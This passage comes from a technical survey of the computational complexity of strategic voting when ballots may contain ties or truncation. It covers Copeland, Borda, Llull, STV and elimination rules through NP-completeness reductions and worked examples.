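If the opponent is p, the margin stays the same. The two manipulators can therefore succeed with ties exactly when they can succeed without them, and the problem stays NP-complete when the number of candidates is unlimited. Supporter counts have a polynomial-time algorithm that works for any number of candidates, but margins cannot have one unless P equals NP.

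The margin version is only partly settled for weighted coalitions and a small fixed number of candidates. It is easy for three candidates. If p does not lose to either rival, p is a co-winner. If p loses to one, p's score is negative, and the contest between a and b can give a negative score to only one of them. The coalition can agree on which one, so it is enough to try having all members vote p > a > b or all vote p > b > a. There seems to be no published result for four or more candidates with tied ballots.

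### Copeland with one manipulator

The problem can also be easy for a single manipulator who has no best ballot. Narodytska and Walsh adapted the greedy method of Bartholdi and colleagues to truncated Copeland ballots by letting it stop early. Before filling each place after the first, the method checks whether any rival's Copeland score is higher than p's. If none is, it leaves the remaining rivals unranked, and the ballot works. Otherwise it gives the next place to a rival who can take it without overtaking p, and it fails if there is none.

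Placing a harmless rival can help p because that rival gets the manipulator's vote against every rival still unranked, which may turn a dangerous rival's win into a tie or loss. Suppose the only sincere ballot is a > b > p and α = ½. After p > a ~ b, p ties with both rivals and scores 1, while a beats b and scores 1½, so the method continues. It cannot place a next, because a would keep its 1½ points. If it places b, then a and b tie, all three candidates score 1, and p is a co-winner. In the four-candidate Copeland example in the previous section, the method stops after placing only p.

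The printed proof of correctness assumes that the method has failed although some truncated ballot B would make p win. Let c be the highest candidate in B that the method has not ranked. If B ranks c, all the other candidates that the method has not ranked are below c in B. Placing c next therefore gives c no more support than B does, so c was harmless and the method should not have stopped.

The proof omits the case where B does not rank c, but the result still holds. Every candidate that B ranks is then already on the method's ballot. Each unranked candidate gets at most as much support from this ballot as from B, because it is tied with fewer candidates and below more of them, so its score is no higher than p's. The ranked candidates were harmless when the method placed them, and later steps do not change their scores. Step 2 would therefore have ended the search with success.

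The same argument works for any rule in which a candidate's score depends on whom the ballot ranks below it, level with it and above it, and never falls when its position against an opponent improves. The margin version of maximin meets this condition, so manipulating it is also easy for a single manipulator with truncated ballots, although it is hard for two.

### Scoring rules with one manipulator

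Under average, neither the tied ballot nor a strict one is always best for a single manipulator, and the right ballot may have ties in several places. A dynamic program, which builds up the answer from solutions to shorter versions of the problem, finds it for any scoring rule:

1. Put p alone in first place, which is safe because average is monotonic. This fixes p's final score.
2. Give each rival a limit, equal to p's final score minus the rival's score from the sincere ballots. The rival may receive up to this many points.
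3. Sort the rivals from the highest limit to the lowest, and assign them to places 2 to m in that order.
4. Cut the sorted list into blocks of tied rivals. A block on places i to j gives each member the mean of si, …, sj, and is allowed if this mean does not exceed the lowest limit in the block.
5. Go through the list from the top. Mark a position as reachable if an allowed block ends there and begins either at the top of the list or just after another reachable position. p can be a co-winner exactly when the end of the list is reachable.

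Sorting the rivals by limit is safe because, if a successful ballot gives more points to a rival with a lower limit than to one with a higher limit, the two can swap places and both stay within their limits. The method is fast because m candidates give only m(m − 1)/2 possible blocks. A manipulator of weight w multiplies all the points on the ballot by w. In the unique-winner model, each rival must stay strictly below its limit.

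In a five-candidate Borda election with one sincere ballot, c ~ d > a ~ b > p, average gives c and d 3.5 points each, a and b 1.5 each, and p none. If the manipulator ranks p first, p finishes with 4 points, so p co-wins only if a and b each gain at most 2.5 points and c and d at most 0.5. The places below p are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Ranking a alone in second place would give it 3 points, which is too many, but tying a and b gives each 2.5. Ranking c alone next would give it 1 point, also too many, but tying c and d gives each 0.5. The ballot p > a ~ b > c ~ d therefore brings every candidate to exactly 4 points. No other ballot makes p a co-winner, because the two ballots distribute 20 points and p can have at most 4, so each of the other four must also have exactly 4. A manipulator restricted to truncated ballots could not make p a co-winner here.

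The other three schemes are simpler. Under min, the tied ballot is best. Under max, breaking ties never hurts, so the greedy method for strict rankings is enough. Under round-down, the points for each group depend only on how many groups there are. For each possible number of groups, the manipulator can put p first, place one rival in each middle group, starting with the rivals that have the highest limits, and leave the rest tied for last. The manipulator therefore has to check at most m − 1 ballots. Every scoring rule is thus easy for one manipulator under all four schemes. With two manipulators, Borda becomes hard under average and round-down, because the limits one must respect depend on the other's ballot.

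### Llull with intransitive voters

For Llull, which is Copeland with α = 1, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra found a polynomial-time algorithm that handles weighted coalitions and any number of candidates when voters may be intransitive (or "irrational," in their terms). Such voters answer each pairwise comparison separately and may report a > b, b > c and c > a together. The algorithm works whether or not voters may also report ties.

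When α = 1, the coalition never wants two rivals to tie, because a tie gives them two points in total and a decided contest gives them only one. The manipulators can therefore all vote the same way on each pair of rivals, and only their total weight matters. The proofs for α below 1 use Partition because the manipulators there must divide their weight, which they never need to do when α = 1.

The algorithm turns the remaining choices into a network-flow problem, which asks how much can pass from a source to a sink through links of limited capacity:

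1. Every manipulator prefers p to each rival, which fixes p's score.
2. For each pair of rivals, the manipulators first side with whichever is ahead among the sincere voters, or with the alphabetically earlier one if they are level. This gives every rival a starting score.
3. Link the source to each rival with a capacity equal to its starting score, and each rival to the sink with a capacity equal to p's score.
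4. Link rival a to rival b with capacity 1 if the coalition is heavy enough to turn a win for a over b into a win for b.
5. p can be a co-winner exactly when a flow exists that fills every link leaving the source.

Each unit of flow from a to b represents reversing one contest, which moves one point from a to b. A flow that fills the links from the source therefore distributes the rivals' points so that no rival exceeds p's score. In the unique-winner model, the capacity of each link to the sink is one lower.

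For example, suppose the sincere ballots are c > p > a > b with weight 3 and a > b > c > p with weight 1, and the coalition has total weight 3. With the coalition's support, p beats a and b but loses to c, and scores 2. The starting scores are 3 for c, 1 for a and 0 for b, so c must lose one point for p to tie it. The coalition has enough weight to reverse c's win over a or c's win over b, but not a's win over b. It can move the point to a with the ordinary ballot p > a > c > b. Moving the point to b means that every manipulator reports a > b, b > c and c > a, which only an intransitive voter can do.

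The algorithm cannot avoid such cycles, so it does not solve the problem for ordinary voters. For them, Llull manipulation by two unweighted voters is NP-complete when the number of candidates is unlimited, with or without ties. The algorithm's speed comes from allowing voters to be inconsistent and does not depend on ties.

The complexity of manipulating Llull elections with weighted coalitions of ordinary voters is known only for some fixed numbers of candidates. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra showed that the three-candidate case stays easy in both winner models when ballots may contain ties. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2012) settled the four-candidate case for strict rankings in *Weighted Manipulation for Four-Candidate Llull Is Easy*. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra describe every larger fixed number of candidates as open.

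The four-candidate algorithm does not automatically cover ballots with ties, because a ballot with ties can succeed where every strict ballot fails. Suppose five sincere voters of weight 1 submit a > b > c > p, b > c > a > p, c > a > b > p, b > c > p > a and a > c > p > b. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by three votes to two. If a single manipulator of weight 3 submits p > a ~ b ~ c, p ties its contests with a and b and loses to c. The cycle among a, b and c remains, so all four candidates score 2 and p is a co-winner. If the manipulator instead ranks the rivals strictly, the highest-ranked rival beats the other two and also gets a point from its contest with p. It then scores 3 and defeats p. Placing p lower does not help either. No published result appears to settle whether weighted Llull manipulation with four candidates stays in P when ballots may contain ties.

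## Reductions: when manipulation stays or becomes hard

For many rules, manipulation stays NP-complete when ballots may contain ties, but the proofs for strict rankings often do not carry over. Those proofs typically put two rivals, a and b, level, so that the coalition's preferred candidate p can win only if the coalition splits its weight equally between them, which solves Partition. If manipulators can instead rank a and b as tied below p (p > a ~ b), the coalition can succeed even when its weights cannot be split equally.

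### Where the old proofs break

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that Borda manipulation is hard with three candidates and strict rankings. Their reduction starts from a list of numbers that sum to 2K. In the election it constructs, 6K − 1 sincere voters submit a > b > p, another 6K − 1 submit b > a > p, and each manipulator's weight is six times a number on the list.

The list 3, 5, 6, 8, 14 has no equal split. Here K is 18, the two sincere groups have 107 voters each, and the coalition has weights 18, 30, 36, 48 and 84, for a total of 216. The sincere ballots give a and b 321 points each. If every manipulator ranks p first, p finishes with 432 points and wins alone only if neither rival gains more than 110. With strict rankings, the coalition gives the rivals 216 points in total, in multiples of 6, so p can win only if each rival gets exactly 108. That requires an equal split, so p cannot win.

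Under average scoring, the whole coalition can submit p > a ~ b. Each rival then gains half a point per unit of weight, or 108 points, and finishes with 429, so p wins alone with 432. The same ballots work for any list, so the election no longer encodes Partition.

The three-candidate Copeland election in the first section, where p is a co-winner only if a and b tie, has the same weakness. If every manipulator submits p > a ~ b, all three contests are ties and p is a co-winner.

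The old Borda proof still holds under round-down, although Narodytska and Walsh write that it fails there too. The strict ballot p > a > b is at least as good for p as p > a ~ b, so ties do not help the coalition.

### Making the tied ballot costly

Narodytska and Walsh nevertheless give a new reduction for round-down Borda, which is simpler than the old one. It starts from a list with sum 2K and uses three candidates:

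1. Sincere voters of weight 3K rank only a, and sincere voters of weight 3K rank only b. Under round-down a ballot with one ranked candidate gives that candidate 1 point, so a and b have 3K points each and p has none.
2. Each number on the list becomes the weight of one manipulator.
3. The manipulators may as well rank p alone in first place. Let x be the weight that votes p > a > b, y the weight that votes p > b > a, and z the weight that votes p > a ~ b, so that x + y + z = 2K.
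4. p gets 2 points per unit of weight from the strict ballots and 1 from the tied ballots, which is 2(x + y) + z, or 2K + x + y.
5. a finishes with 3K + x, so p matches a only if y is at least K. b finishes with 3K + y, so p matches b only if x is at least K.
6. Since the three weights add up to 2K, x and y must both equal K, and z must be 0.

p can therefore be a co-winner exactly when the list has an equal split. With 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, K is 16 and each rival starts on 48 points. The members with weights 6 and 10 vote p > a > b, the other three vote p > b > a, and all three candidates finish on 64.

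With weights 3, 5, 6, 8 and 14, each rival starts with 54 points. The most even split is 17 against 19, which gives p 72 points, a 71 and b 73. If the member with weight 5, who supported b, submits p > a ~ b instead, b falls to 68 but p falls to 67, behind both rivals. p loses one point for each unit of weight on a tied ballot, and it has none to spare.

### Fixing a difference between two groups

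Under average scoring, ranking a and b as tied does not lower p's score. Every Borda ballot with p alone in first place gives p 2 points and gives a and b a total of 1 point. A manipulator of weight w can only choose whether to give a w more points than b, give b w more points than a, or give them equal points. If a and b have equal scores from the sincere voters, the coalition can keep them equal by tying them on every ballot. A hard election must therefore start with a fixed gap between the scores of a and b, so that the coalition has to make up exactly that difference.

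Deciding whether it can do so is a variant of Partition in which some numbers may be left out. Three teams proposed versions of it:

- Menon and Larson use Fixed-Difference Subset Sum. Given a list with sum 2K, the problem is to decide whether two selections with no member in common have sums that differ by exactly K.
- Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra use Partition′. The input is a list of even numbers and an even target, and the problem is to divide the list into three groups A, B and C so that the sum of A exceeds the sum of B by the target. (Menon and Larson give the name Partition′ to a different problem.)
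- Narodytska and Walsh use a list in which every number appears twice, and the problem is to decide whether some selection adds up to a given target. Taking two, one or no copies of a number w has the same effect as adding w, adding nothing or subtracting w, apart from a constant.

The list 1, 2, 9 has no equal split, but it has a solution to the first problem, because 9 − (1 + 2) = 6, which is half its sum of 12. The list 1, 1, 8 has no solution. Its sum is 10, so two selections would have to differ by 5, but the difference is at least 6 if one of them contains the 8 and at most 2 otherwise.

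Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra prove that their version is NP-complete by a reduction from Partition. For a list of t numbers with sum 2K, they replace the i-th number, k, with the pair 4^(t+1)·k + 4^i and 4^i. The target is 4^(t+1)·K + 4^1 + … + 4^t, which in base 4 has the digit 1 in each pair's place. A pair can contribute between −2 and 2 to its place, and only 1 gives the right digit, so A must contain exactly one number from each pair and B must be empty. The large parts of the numbers in A then add up to 4^(t+1)·K, so the corresponding numbers in the original list add up to K, half the list's sum.

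For the list 1, 2, 3, the pairs are (260, 4), (528, 16) and (832, 64), and the target is 852. The selection 832 + 16 + 4 reaches the target and corresponds to the split 3 = 1 + 2.

The choice of base 4 matters because the proof printed in *Complexity of Manipulation in Elections with Top-truncated Ballots*, which uses powers of two, has a gap. That proof maps the list 2, 5, 1 to the pairs 18 and 16, 37 and 32, and 65 and 64, with a target difference of 116. The list cannot be split into two parts with equal sums, yet (37 + 32 + 65) − 18 = 116. In base 2, adding both numbers of one pair and subtracting a number from the next lower pair can give the same digits as adding one number from each. The theorem is still correct. In the base-4 construction, the numbers always add up to twice the target, so the proof also covers Fixed-Difference Subset Sum.

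Menon and Larson's reduction for average scoring can then use strict sincere ballots. For Borda, with all weights divided by three, the sincere ballots are b > a > p with weight 3K, a > b > p with weight K, and a > p > b with weight 2K. Each manipulator's weight is twice a number on the list. For the list 1, 2, 9, K is 6 and the manipulators have weights 2, 4 and 18.

| Ballots | a | b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
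| Sincere ballots only | 54 | 42 | 12 |
| All three manipulators vote p > a ~ b | 66 | 54 | 60 |
| Weight 18 votes p > b > a, weights 2 and 4 vote p > a > b | 60 | 60 | 60 |

p finishes with 60 if every manipulator ranks it first. a can then gain only 6 points and b only 18, and the coalition has exactly 24 points to give them. b must therefore receive 12 more than a, and the third row shows the only way to arrange it. With the list 1, 1, 8 the manipulators weigh 2, 2 and 16, a can gain 5 points and b 15, and the heaviest member alone exceeds one of these limits whichever ballot it chooses.

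Narodytska and Walsh had already proved the three-candidate Borda case with their doubled list. They showed that the doubled-list problem is hard by a long reduction from the satisfiability problem for logical formulas, and they report that the proof is much simpler with four candidates.

### Scoring rules with three candidates

Menon and Larson determined the complexity of weighted manipulation for every three-candidate scoring rule under min, round-down and average. Rules that differ only by rescaling count as the same rule, and the table leaves out the trivial rule that gives every candidate the same score.

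| Ballots and scheme | Plurality | Veto | Every other rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rankings | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Ties allowed, min | P | P | P |
| Ties allowed, round-down | P | P | NP-complete |
| Ties allowed, average | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Under average, one proof covers the whole row. We can shift the scores of any three-candidate rule so that last place scores 0. A ballot with p first then gives p a score of s1 and gives the rivals a total of s2, however they are ranked. Except under plurality, where s2 is also 0, the coalition has to distribute these points with a fixed difference, as it does under Borda.

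Under round-down, the tied ballot gives p only s2 points and gives the rivals none. The ratio of s1 to s2 determines whether this is a good choice. The table compares p's lead per unit of weight from the tied ballot with its average lead when half the coalition votes p > a > b and half votes p > b > a.

| Scores | Lead over a and b from p > a > b | Average lead from an even division | Lead from p > a ~ b |
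|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 (Borda) | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 0 | 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4, 3, 0 | 1 and 4 | 2.5 | 3 |

The first of the proof's three cases is when s1 is more than 1.5 times s2, as under Borda. An even division is then better than tying, and the election can be balanced so that p loses if any weight goes on tied ballots. The reduction in this case is from ordinary Partition. In the second case, s1 is exactly 1.5 times s2. A tied ballot then has the same effect as half a vote each way, as it does under average, and the proof uses the fixed-difference problem.

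If s1 is less than one and a half times s2, tying is better than an even division, and a coalition facing two level rivals would simply tie them. Menon and Larson therefore put a further ahead of p than b is, so that p can catch both only if part of the coalition ties the rivals and part ranks b above a. With scores 4, 3, 0 and the list 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, the manipulators have weights 18, 30, 36, 48 and 60, and p starts 672 points behind a and 384 behind b. Let z be the weight on the tied ballot, x the weight on p > a > b and y the weight on p > b > a, with a total of 192:

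- To catch a, p needs 3z + x + 4y ≥ 672.
- To catch b, p needs 3z + 4x + y ≥ 384.

Adding the two conditions gives 6z + 5(x + y) ≥ 1,056. Since x + y = 192 − z, z must be at least 96. The first condition simplifies to z + 3x ≤ 96, so z is exactly 96, x is 0 and y is 96. The coalition has to split into two halves of equal weight, one of which ties the rivals. Here the members with weights 36 and 60 can tie them while the others vote p > b > a.

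Menon and Larson consider only truncated ballots, but with three candidates their hardness results also hold when manipulators may submit any weak order. If manipulators lose nothing by ranking p alone in first place, they need only the ballots p > a > b, p > b > a and p > a ~ b, which are all top orders. Ranking p alone in first place never hurts them under average, because the scheme is monotonic. Round-down is not monotonic in general, but the same holds with three candidates, because any ballot that does not rank p alone in first place gives p a lead of at most s2 over each rival, and p > a ~ b gives it exactly s2 over both.

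The sincere ballots in these proofs contain no ties. Manipulation therefore stays hard even if only the manipulators use them.

### Copeland with few candidates

For Copeland with α = ½, Narodytska and Walsh proved hardness for four candidates. Their sincere voters submit a > b > c > p and a > c > b > p, each with weight K, and the coalition has total weight 2K. If everyone in the coalition ranks p first, p ties with every rival. No rival may then win more contests than it loses, so every manipulator must rank both b and c above a, and b and c must tie with each other. A truncated ballot that ranks b and c above a must also order them, so the coalition has to divide its weight equally between b > c and c > b. The proof does not extend to weak orders, because every manipulator can meet these requirements by voting p > b ~ c > a.

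They conjectured in 2014 that three candidates are enough, and expected any proof to be as involved as their proof for average Borda. Menon and Larson, and independently Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, proved the conjecture in 2015 for every rational α with 0 ≤ α < 1. The proof is short if it reduces from a fixed-difference problem.

Take the list 1, 2, 9 again. Sincere voters of weight 18 submit a > b > p, sincere voters of weight 6 submit b > a > p, and the manipulators have weights 2, 4 and 18. The argument runs as follows:

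1. As in the Copeland election in the first section, all the manipulators rank p first, which ties p with both rivals, here at 24 votes to 24. Because α is below 1, p is then a co-winner only if a and b also tie.
2. The sincere voters prefer a to b by 18 to 6. The coalition must therefore give b 12 more votes than a in this contest.
3. Doubling the list doubled the required difference from 6 to 12, so the coalition succeeds exactly when the list solves the fixed-difference problem. Here the member with weight 18 votes p > b > a and the other two vote p > a > b.

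If all three manipulators tie a and b instead, a beats b and wins the election.

The printed proof by Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra incorrectly specifies how much weight each of the three ballots must receive. In this example it would require weight 12 on p > b > a, 0 on p > a > b and 12 on the tied ballot, but the solution above has weights 18, 6 and 0. The error does not affect the theorem, because the argument needs only the difference between the two groups.

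The theorem also covers bottom orders. The old proof is enough for these because, with three candidates, a bottom order that ranks p alone in first place has no ties.

The unique-winner model gives a different answer for most values of α:

| Value of α | p must be among the winners | p must win alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Between 0 and 1 | NP-complete | P |
| 1 (Llull) | P | P |

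Faliszewski and colleagues established this pattern for strict rankings, and Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra showed that it also holds with ties. To win alone, p must beat at least one rival and not lose to the other. If p beats both, the order of the rivals does not matter. Suppose p beats b and ties with a, so that p scores 1 + α. If a beats b, a also scores 1 + α and p does not win alone. The coalition therefore helps p most if every member votes p > b > a. If b then beats a, b scores 1, which is less than p's score as long as α is above 0. The coalition does not need to split its votes, so the problem is easy.

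When α is 0, p scores only 1 in this situation, and b would match that score by beating a. So a and b must tie, and the coalition again has to produce an exact difference. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra prove that this case is hard, using the sincere ballots a > p > b and b > a > p, which leave a ahead of b.

### Borda with two unweighted manipulators

Davies and colleagues used a reduction from Permutation Sum to prove that Borda manipulation is hard for two unweighted voters with strict rankings. Narodytska and Walsh showed that the same reduction also works for truncated ballots under round-down and average.

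In the election, one rival starts exactly as far ahead of p as two strict ballots can make up, so both manipulators must give p the full score for first place and this rival 0 points. Under average, a candidate gets 0 points only if it is alone in last place. Truncated ballots allow ties only in last place, so both manipulators must submit strict rankings. Under round-down, leaving out two or more candidates reduces p's lead over this rival on that ballot, and leaving out just one is the same as ranking it last. Under both rules, the manipulators therefore face the original problem.

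The result extends to weak orders under Borda with round-down. Suppose a manipulator's ballot ranks p alone in first place and ties some rivals below. Moving one tied rival just above the others adds a group to the ballot, which gives p one more point and every other candidate at most one more. Breaking ties therefore never reduces p's lead, so two manipulators who can succeed with ties can also succeed without them.

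The argument for average does not extend in this way. A weak order may tie rivals in the middle of the ballot while keeping the dangerous rival last, and each tied rival then receives the average of the points for the tied places. Permutation Sum does not allow such scores, because each manipulator must assign each whole number from 1 to n exactly once.

Much less is known about other scoring rules in the unweighted case. *Determining Winners in Elections with Absent Votes* (2023) studies a closely related problem, in which some truncated votes are still missing, and leaves its complexity open for scoring rules in general.

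### A rule under which ties create hardness

In all the cases so far, allowing ties makes manipulation easier or leaves its complexity unchanged. Narodytska and Walsh constructed an example in which ties make it harder. They modified Borda so that a ballot ranking k of the m candidates gives them k + 1, k, …, 2 points in order and gives the rest 0. A complete ballot therefore gives m + 1 points for first place and 2 for last.

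On complete ballots, this rule is Borda with two points added for every candidate, so it elects the same candidates as Borda. But if a voter truncates a complete ballot by omitting its last candidate, p loses 1 point and the omitted candidate loses 2, so p gains a point on that candidate.

The hard elections use the candidates from the Permutation Sum reduction plus one more, d, who starts 2m points ahead of p. If both manipulators submit complete ballots, they can raise p by 2(m + 1) points but must give d at least 4, so d stays ahead by 2. If only one submits a complete ballot, d stays ahead by 1. If both rank everyone except d, they raise p by 2m and give d nothing, so p ties with d. If they leave out anyone else, p stays behind d.

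With the Permutation Sum list 3, 4, 5 there are seven candidates: p, a harmless candidate y, rivals r1, r2 and r3, the dangerous rival z, and d. Measured from p's starting score, r1 starts 7 points ahead, r2 6, r3 5, z 10 and d 14, while y is no higher than p. The manipulators can submit these two ballots:

- p > y > r2 > r3 > r1 > z, with d unranked
- p > y > r3 > r1 > r2 > z, with d unranked

Each gives 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 points in order. Candidate p gains 14, r1 gains 7, r2 gains 8, r3 gains 9 and z gains 4, so these candidates and d tie at 14 points above p's starting score. Candidate y gains 12 and finishes behind them, so p is a co-winner.

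In this class of elections, manipulators with complete ballots can never succeed, so the answer to the decision problem is always no. With truncated ballots, the problem is as hard as Permutation Sum. But truncation adds hardness only within this class, because over all elections manipulation under this rule is already hard for two manipulators with complete ballots. The result also depends on an unusual scoring scheme in which last place on a complete ballot is worth 2 points and an unranked candidate gets none. When voters are single-peaked, ties turn manipulation from easy to hard under some natural rules.

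### What three-candidate hardness leaves open

As with strict rankings, the weighted hardness results depend on large weights. For a Partition list of 20 numbers, the base-4 construction produces a coalition of 40 members, half of them with weights above 4 trillion. When weights are modest, a program can tabulate every difference in support between a and b that the coalition can produce under average Borda or three-candidate Copeland. For 100 members with weights up to 1,000, there are at most 200,001 differences, and filling the table takes about 60 million steps.

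Unweighted coalitions also remain easy to handle when there are few candidates, because allowing ties only adds a fixed number of possible ballots.

Hardness with three candidates also does not automatically carry over to elections with more candidates. For strict rankings, *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* extends results to such elections by adding "dummy" candidates who have no chance of winning. Menon and Larson warn that this step needs its own proof, and mention a rule under which each voter vetoes three candidates. When voters' preferences are single-peaked, manipulating this rule is NP-complete with five candidates but easy with six or more.

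For Copeland with α below 1 and p among the winners, adding a dummy candidate d keeps the problem as hard as before. The construction adds two sincere ballots, a > b > p > d and p > b > a > d, with the same very large weight. Together they leave the margins among a, b and p unchanged, and they make d lose to all three by more than the coalition can reverse. Each of the three therefore gains one point, which leaves their relative scores unchanged.

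Adding dummy candidates also works for Borda and veto under average scoring. If the dummies are far behind, the manipulators can rank p first, the dummies next, and a and b in the last two places. No ballot can give a and b a lower combined score. The last two places differ by one point, as they do with three candidates, so the coalition faces the same fixed-difference problem.

A general result for scoring rules is harder to state because a rule's scores for three candidates do not determine its scores for four. Extra candidates also allow ballots that are not possible with three, and under round-down the number of groups on a ballot changes the score of every place. Menon and Larson leave the classification for more than three candidates to future work.

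NP-completeness concerns the worst case. For unweighted Borda with strict rankings, Davies and colleagues tested a heuristic that repeatedly picks the rival with the most room per remaining ballot and gives it the largest score that fits. On 32,502 randomly generated elections with 4 to 128 candidates, it found a smallest possible successful coalition in about 99 percent of cases.

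## Proofs that carry results over from strict rankings

Many hardness results for strict rankings carry over to rankings with ties without a new reduction. The sincere ballots in the elections that the original reduction constructs are strict, so the reduction still works if tied ballots never let the manipulators succeed where strict ballots would fail. To prove this for a given rule, it is enough to show that the manipulators can replace each tied ballot with a strict one and still make their preferred candidate p win.

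A proof that manipulation remains easy must also show that the algorithm for strict rankings works on sincere voters' ballots, which may now contain ties. This is usually simple, because most of these algorithms require only that the votes can be counted.

### Max scoring and bottom orders

The first two replacements are short derivations from the definitions that Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra give.

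Ties never help a manipulator under max, because a strict ballot that breaks the ties can replace the tied one without hurting p, as long as p comes first within its own group. For example, under five-candidate Borda the ballot a ~ p > b ~ c > d gives a and p 4 points each, b and c 2 each and d none. The ballot p > a > b > c > d still gives p 4 points, but a drops to 3 and c to 1. With a fixed number of candidates, weighted manipulation under max is therefore NP-complete for every scoring rule except plurality and the trivial rule, as it is with strict rankings. Borda manipulation also stays hard with two unweighted manipulators.

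For bottom orders, a strict vote can replace the manipulator's tied vote under all four schemes. Every candidate below the top group gets the usual points for its place. The manipulator can move p to first place, leave the candidates who were below p where they are, and put the rest in between in any order. Rivals who were level with p or above it now get no more points than p. Rivals who were below p keep their points, and p loses none, so p's lead over each rival never shrinks.

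Borda manipulation under min therefore stays NP-complete with bottom orders, although it is easy with top orders. The ballot that makes it easy, p > a ~ b, is not a bottom order.

The argument does not extend to head-to-head rules, because a tie between two rivals can matter even if both are ranked above p. One example is Copeland with α = 0 and four sincere ballots: b > c > p > a, c > b > p > a, a > b > c > p and p > a > c > b. Candidates a, b and c tie with one another, p beats a by three votes to one, and b and c each beat p by the same margin. So p, b and c score 1 each, and a scores 0. If a single manipulator submits a strict ballot, the highest-ranked of the three rivals beats the other two and scores at least 2, while p stays on 1. The bottom order a ~ b ~ c > p keeps p among the winners, even though it ranks p last.

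### Single transferable vote

Narodytska and Walsh proved that truncated ballots never help a coalition under STV. Suppose some truncated ballots make p win. Each manipulator can complete the ballot as follows:

1. If the ballot does not rank p, add p directly after the ranked candidates.
2. Add all the other missing candidates below, in any order.

A ballot that already ranked p never counts for anyone below p, because p is never eliminated. A ballot that did not rank p counts as it did originally until all its ranked candidates are eliminated, and then it counts for p instead of being exhausted. So in every round, p has at least as many votes as in the original count, and every other candidate has the same number. The candidate who originally had the fewest votes therefore still has the fewest, so the eliminations happen in the same order and p wins.

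For example, suppose nine sincere voters submit p > a > b, six submit a > b > p and seven submit b > p > a, and two manipulators want p to win. If they rank p first, a is eliminated with 6 votes and b then beats p by 13 to 11. If they rank only a, the first-round totals are 9 for p, 8 for a and 7 for b, so b is eliminated and p beats a by 16 to 8. The ballot a > p > b produces the same count.

The earlier hardness results for STV therefore also hold for truncated ballots. They include Bartholdi and Orlin's result for a single unweighted voter and Conitzer and Sandholm's for a weighted coalition with three candidates.

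The known algorithms also carry over from strict rankings. Coleman and Teague (2007), in *On The Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, showed that unweighted STV manipulation is hard only if both the number of voters and the number of candidates are unlimited. According to *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (2026), Coleman and Teague's method is still the best exact algorithm for coalitions, with a running time proportional to m!·n for m candidates and n voters. A computer can check the roughly 3.6 million orders in which ten candidates can be eliminated, but twenty candidates have more than 10^18 possible orders.

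### Other elimination rules

The STV argument also works for the elimination version of any scoring rule under min, if the manipulators add the missing candidates with p first and the others in reverse order of elimination. In the round that removes candidate c, a ballot that originally ranked c gives c the same points as before. On a ballot that did not, c is now below all the other remaining candidates and gets the score for last place, as it did before. No other candidate gets fewer points than before, so c still has the lowest score.

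The argument also covers eliminate(Borda), or Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score. Narodytska and Walsh write that truncation affects Borda-style elimination rules such as Baldwin's and Nanson's, but they do not say how these rules score truncated ballots. For Baldwin's rule under min, the argument shows that truncation does not let a coalition manipulate any additional elections. The argument fails under average, because completing a ballot that ranks c can take points from some unranked candidates. It also fails for Nanson's rule, which compares every candidate with the mean score, because truncated ballots lower the mean.

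For eliminate(veto), Menon and Larson give a simpler replacement, in which every manipulator casts the same strict ballot. Suppose that, with truncated ballots, c1 is eliminated first, then c2, and so on until only p is left. The manipulators can instead all rank the candidates in reverse order of elimination, with p first and c1 last. In each round, every manipulator then vetoes only the candidate due to be eliminated. A ballot can count against a candidate at most once, so no other ballots could do more to remove that candidate.

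A coalition can therefore try every elimination order that ends with p, with all its members casting the matching ballot each time so that their weights add up. With five candidates there are only 24 such orders. Weighted manipulation of eliminate(veto) is thus easy for any fixed number of candidates. The coalition can deal with one rival at a time, whereas under ordinary veto it has to divide its vetoes among its rivals.

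With an unlimited number of candidates, there are too many orders to try, and *Eliminating the Weakest Link* proves that manipulating eliminate(veto) is NP-hard even for a single voter. The replacement argument extends this result to a voter who may truncate the ballot.

Menon and Larson state their theorem only for the unique-winner model. Under their convention, all the remaining candidates win if they have the same score, so truncation can make p a co-winner when no strict ballot does. Suppose the sincere ballots are a > b > p, b > a > p, a > p > b and b > p > a. These place p last twice, and a and b last once each. If one manipulator submits p > a ~ b, each candidate has two last places and all three win. If the manipulator submits p > a > b instead, a has only one last place, while b and p have two each. Then either p is eliminated, or b is eliminated and a beats p by three votes to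 two.

The exception disappears if the rule keeps removing one candidate at a time even when all of them are tied, and counts p as a winner if some way of breaking the ties elects it. In the example, p > a ~ b then also fails, because p loses to whichever rival remains.

### The lowest-score problem

Menon and Larson prove that weighted manipulation with three candidates and truncated ballots is NP-complete for every scoring elimination rule except eliminate(veto). They start from a problem that Coleman and Teague introduced about a single round of scoring. Given a set of weighted sincere ballots, the manipulators' weights and a disliked candidate h, the task is to decide whether the manipulators can vote so that h has the lowest score.

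Under veto this is easy, because every manipulator ranks h last. Coleman and Teague showed that with strict rankings it is NP-complete for every other scoring rule. Under plurality, for example, ranking h last is not enough, because second and last place both earn 0 points. The manipulators must raise both other candidates' scores past h's, which may require splitting their weight equally between them.

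Truncation does not change the complexity of the lowest-score problem under min. The manipulator can complete any truncated ballot by adding the missing candidates below the ranked ones, placing h last if it is missing and otherwise using any order. This leaves h's points unchanged, and no other candidate loses any.

The reduction then adds three sincere ballots, p > b > h, b > h > p and h > p > b. They all have the same weight, which is greater than the combined weight of all the other voters. Each candidate comes first, second and third once, so the three ballots leave the first-round differences unchanged. They decide the last round, however:

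- If h goes out first, p beats b on two of the three ballots and wins.
- If b goes out first, h beats p on two of the three ballots and wins.

The coalition can therefore make p win exactly when it can give h the lowest score in the first round.

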